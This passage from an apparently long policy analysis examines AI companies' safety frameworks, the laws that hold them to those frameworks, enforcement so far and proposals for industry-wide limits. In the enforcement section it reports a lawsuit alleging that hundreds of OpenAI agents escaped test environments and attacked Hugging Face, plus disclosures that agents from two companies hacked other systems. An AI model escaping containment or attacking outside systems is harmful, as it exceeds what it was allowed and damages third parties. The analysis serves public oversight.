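All five changes in the table loosened a rule. If companies were changing their rules only because they had learned more, some of the changes should have tightened them. Anthropic did, however, add duties in February 2026, such as the Risk Reports, and later made it easier for a weapon to count as catastrophic under its novel weapons threshold.

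Another way to judge a company is to ignore its current policy and ask what it would have promised several years earlier, when the dangerous models were still hypothetical. The company then gains no advantage by loosening a rule just before it would apply. This method is prone to hindsight, because critics can imagine promises that no company would have made. An auditor can reduce that problem by applying the company's actual old documents to its new models.

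Published policies can contain mistakes. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for ASL-3 protections once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024, the company decided that this level didn't justify ASL-3 and should lead only to more testing and faster preparation. If a model reached that level without ASL-3 protections, an auditor using the 2023 text would record a missed response, while Anthropic would say it had corrected an error. The auditor can't determine who is right by comparing the two versions, but can list the changes that the company should have to explain.

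### What the law requires

Since 2026, companies have no longer been entirely free to ignore their own frameworks. The table shows how far the main laws go.

| Law | Does it require a particular response? | Must a company follow its own framework? | Disclosure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | Yes | Framework, reports on new models and serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
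| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | Framework and serious incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In general terms | Yes, if it signed the code | Mainly to the regulator | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to publish required documents or making false statements about risk, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). But the developer decides what goes into the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers might lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose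 the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it.

That is a sensible way to learn about the risks. The Carnegie report treats the law as a first step and recommends stronger outside evaluation, better information on serious incidents, and preparation for AI that improves itself. Some of the report's contributors have since joined the companies concerned, including one writer who went to Anthropic and one adviser who went to OpenAI.

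A law that only makes companies keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is almost impossible to break, unlike xAI's 50 percent limit on lying. SB 53 also doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework. It requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the February change could have been lawful even if the law had covered the pause.

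It is also unclear which promises the law covers. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, and OpenAI has its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which leaves out the halt for Critical models. A regulator may be able to enforce only the document written for regulators, which is the less demanding one. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, it relied on the *Preparedness Framework*. The same accusation could be harder to sustain now because OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May.

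New York's law is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025, when her office announced the penalties in the table, and it was due to take effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills are converging on a duty to implement and publish safety frameworks.

The European rules come closest to requiring a response. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the voluntary code promise not to proceed with a model while its risks are unacceptable, and they may have to restrict or withdraw it. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now inspect models, restrict their sale and issue fines, so it can impose a response if a company doesn't act.

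The penalties differ greatly in size. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum penalty in California. If a month's delay would cost that company $50 million, a single Californian penalty wouldn't persuade it to wait, even if it were certain to be caught, though the prospect of bad publicity or a broader lawsuit might.

A company that breaks the law may also escape detection. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules. California has since passed laws on independent organizations that can assess AI systems and on a register of AI auditors, which could partly fill this gap.

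### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a penalty for breaking its own safety framework. The largest test so far has been the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). One likely reason is that the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, had earlier proposed a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

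California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued OpenAI anyway. He opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August 2026 and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that such tests were run under strict control. No court has ruled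 on these allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Lawyers can use the unfair competition law to base claims on violations of other laws, so SB 53 might still play a part. The older laws may cover more than SB 53 does, because they apply to misleading statements and dangerous conduct whether or not a framework mentions them. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could commit OpenAI to specific steps, though only after the harm had occurred.

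European regulators are at an earlier stage. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research may cover such tests. If they are right, Europe's power to restrict sales could be useless against a model that causes harm before it is sold.

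### Proposals for shared limits

Williams and Freund argue that if no company can hold back alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But The Next Web reported in October that a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

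*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole industry. The speed limit has the clearest response. Assessments, audits and resident evaluators would mainly produce better information.

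Several other proposals appeared within weeks of each other. The table shows the action each one calls for. The entries on Congress are based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of the three bills had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | AI reaches an agreed margin above human ability | Go no further without showing adequate safeguards | Developers, by agreement |
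| Anthropic's waiting period | It finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Keep the model out of research on more capable AI for 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Much the same | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Lawmakers |
| California's recommendations | An emergency, or AI that designs its successors | Shut the system down, or cap its development and use | The state |
| FRONTIER Act | The government finds a model dangerous | Block it | A federal regulator |
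| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | No release without approval | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | A dangerous model, or capabilities that grow too fast | Block the model, or limit the growth | A federal regulator |

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their limits on November 30. The Next Web reports that they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal has the right form because developers would have to stop at each limit unless they could show their safeguards were adequate. But nobody has defined "adequate" or chosen who would judge it, which is also the problem with OpenAI's halt for Critical models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. If he is right, a company could stay within the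 limit while its models became more dangerous.

Anthropic's promised waiting period is much more definite because it has a trigger, an action and a length, although Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise, which Anthropic calls an experiment and a small first step. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

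Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. If a new model makes research 25 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take 11.2 days with the new one. The company would lose only 2.8 days per generation, or about 17 days over six. Even with a 90-day wait, the loss would be 18 days per generation.

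The wait also ends after two weeks, whether or not the model has passed a test. Staff can use that time to look for problems, but the promise includes no required response if they find one. Anthropic could fix this when it turns its new measures into a formal framework, as Amodei hopes to do over time. For example, the wait could continue until an outside evaluator confirms that the monitoring works on the new model.

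Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This response is more drastic than any in the company's policy, but it has no test, no deadline and nobody responsible for it. It depends on a change of mind among people who built a company on the belief that AI can be built safely.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the state's recommendations from November. The state would write baseline standards that every developer must meet, instead of letting each write its own. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, so there would be a procedure to follow if they were ordered to stop. Lawmakers would still have to define what counts as an emergency, or officials could end up arguing over ambiguous evidence, as companies do now.

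Of the proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act has the clearest default. If a regulator can only block models, a release goes ahead when the regulator is slow, understaffed or unsure. If a release needs approval, the same delay keeps the model off the market, which gives the developer a reason to supply better evidence quickly. Safe models would have to wait too, and approval before release wouldn't by itself stop an accident during training. The SAFE AI Act draft addresses the risk during training by putting government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.
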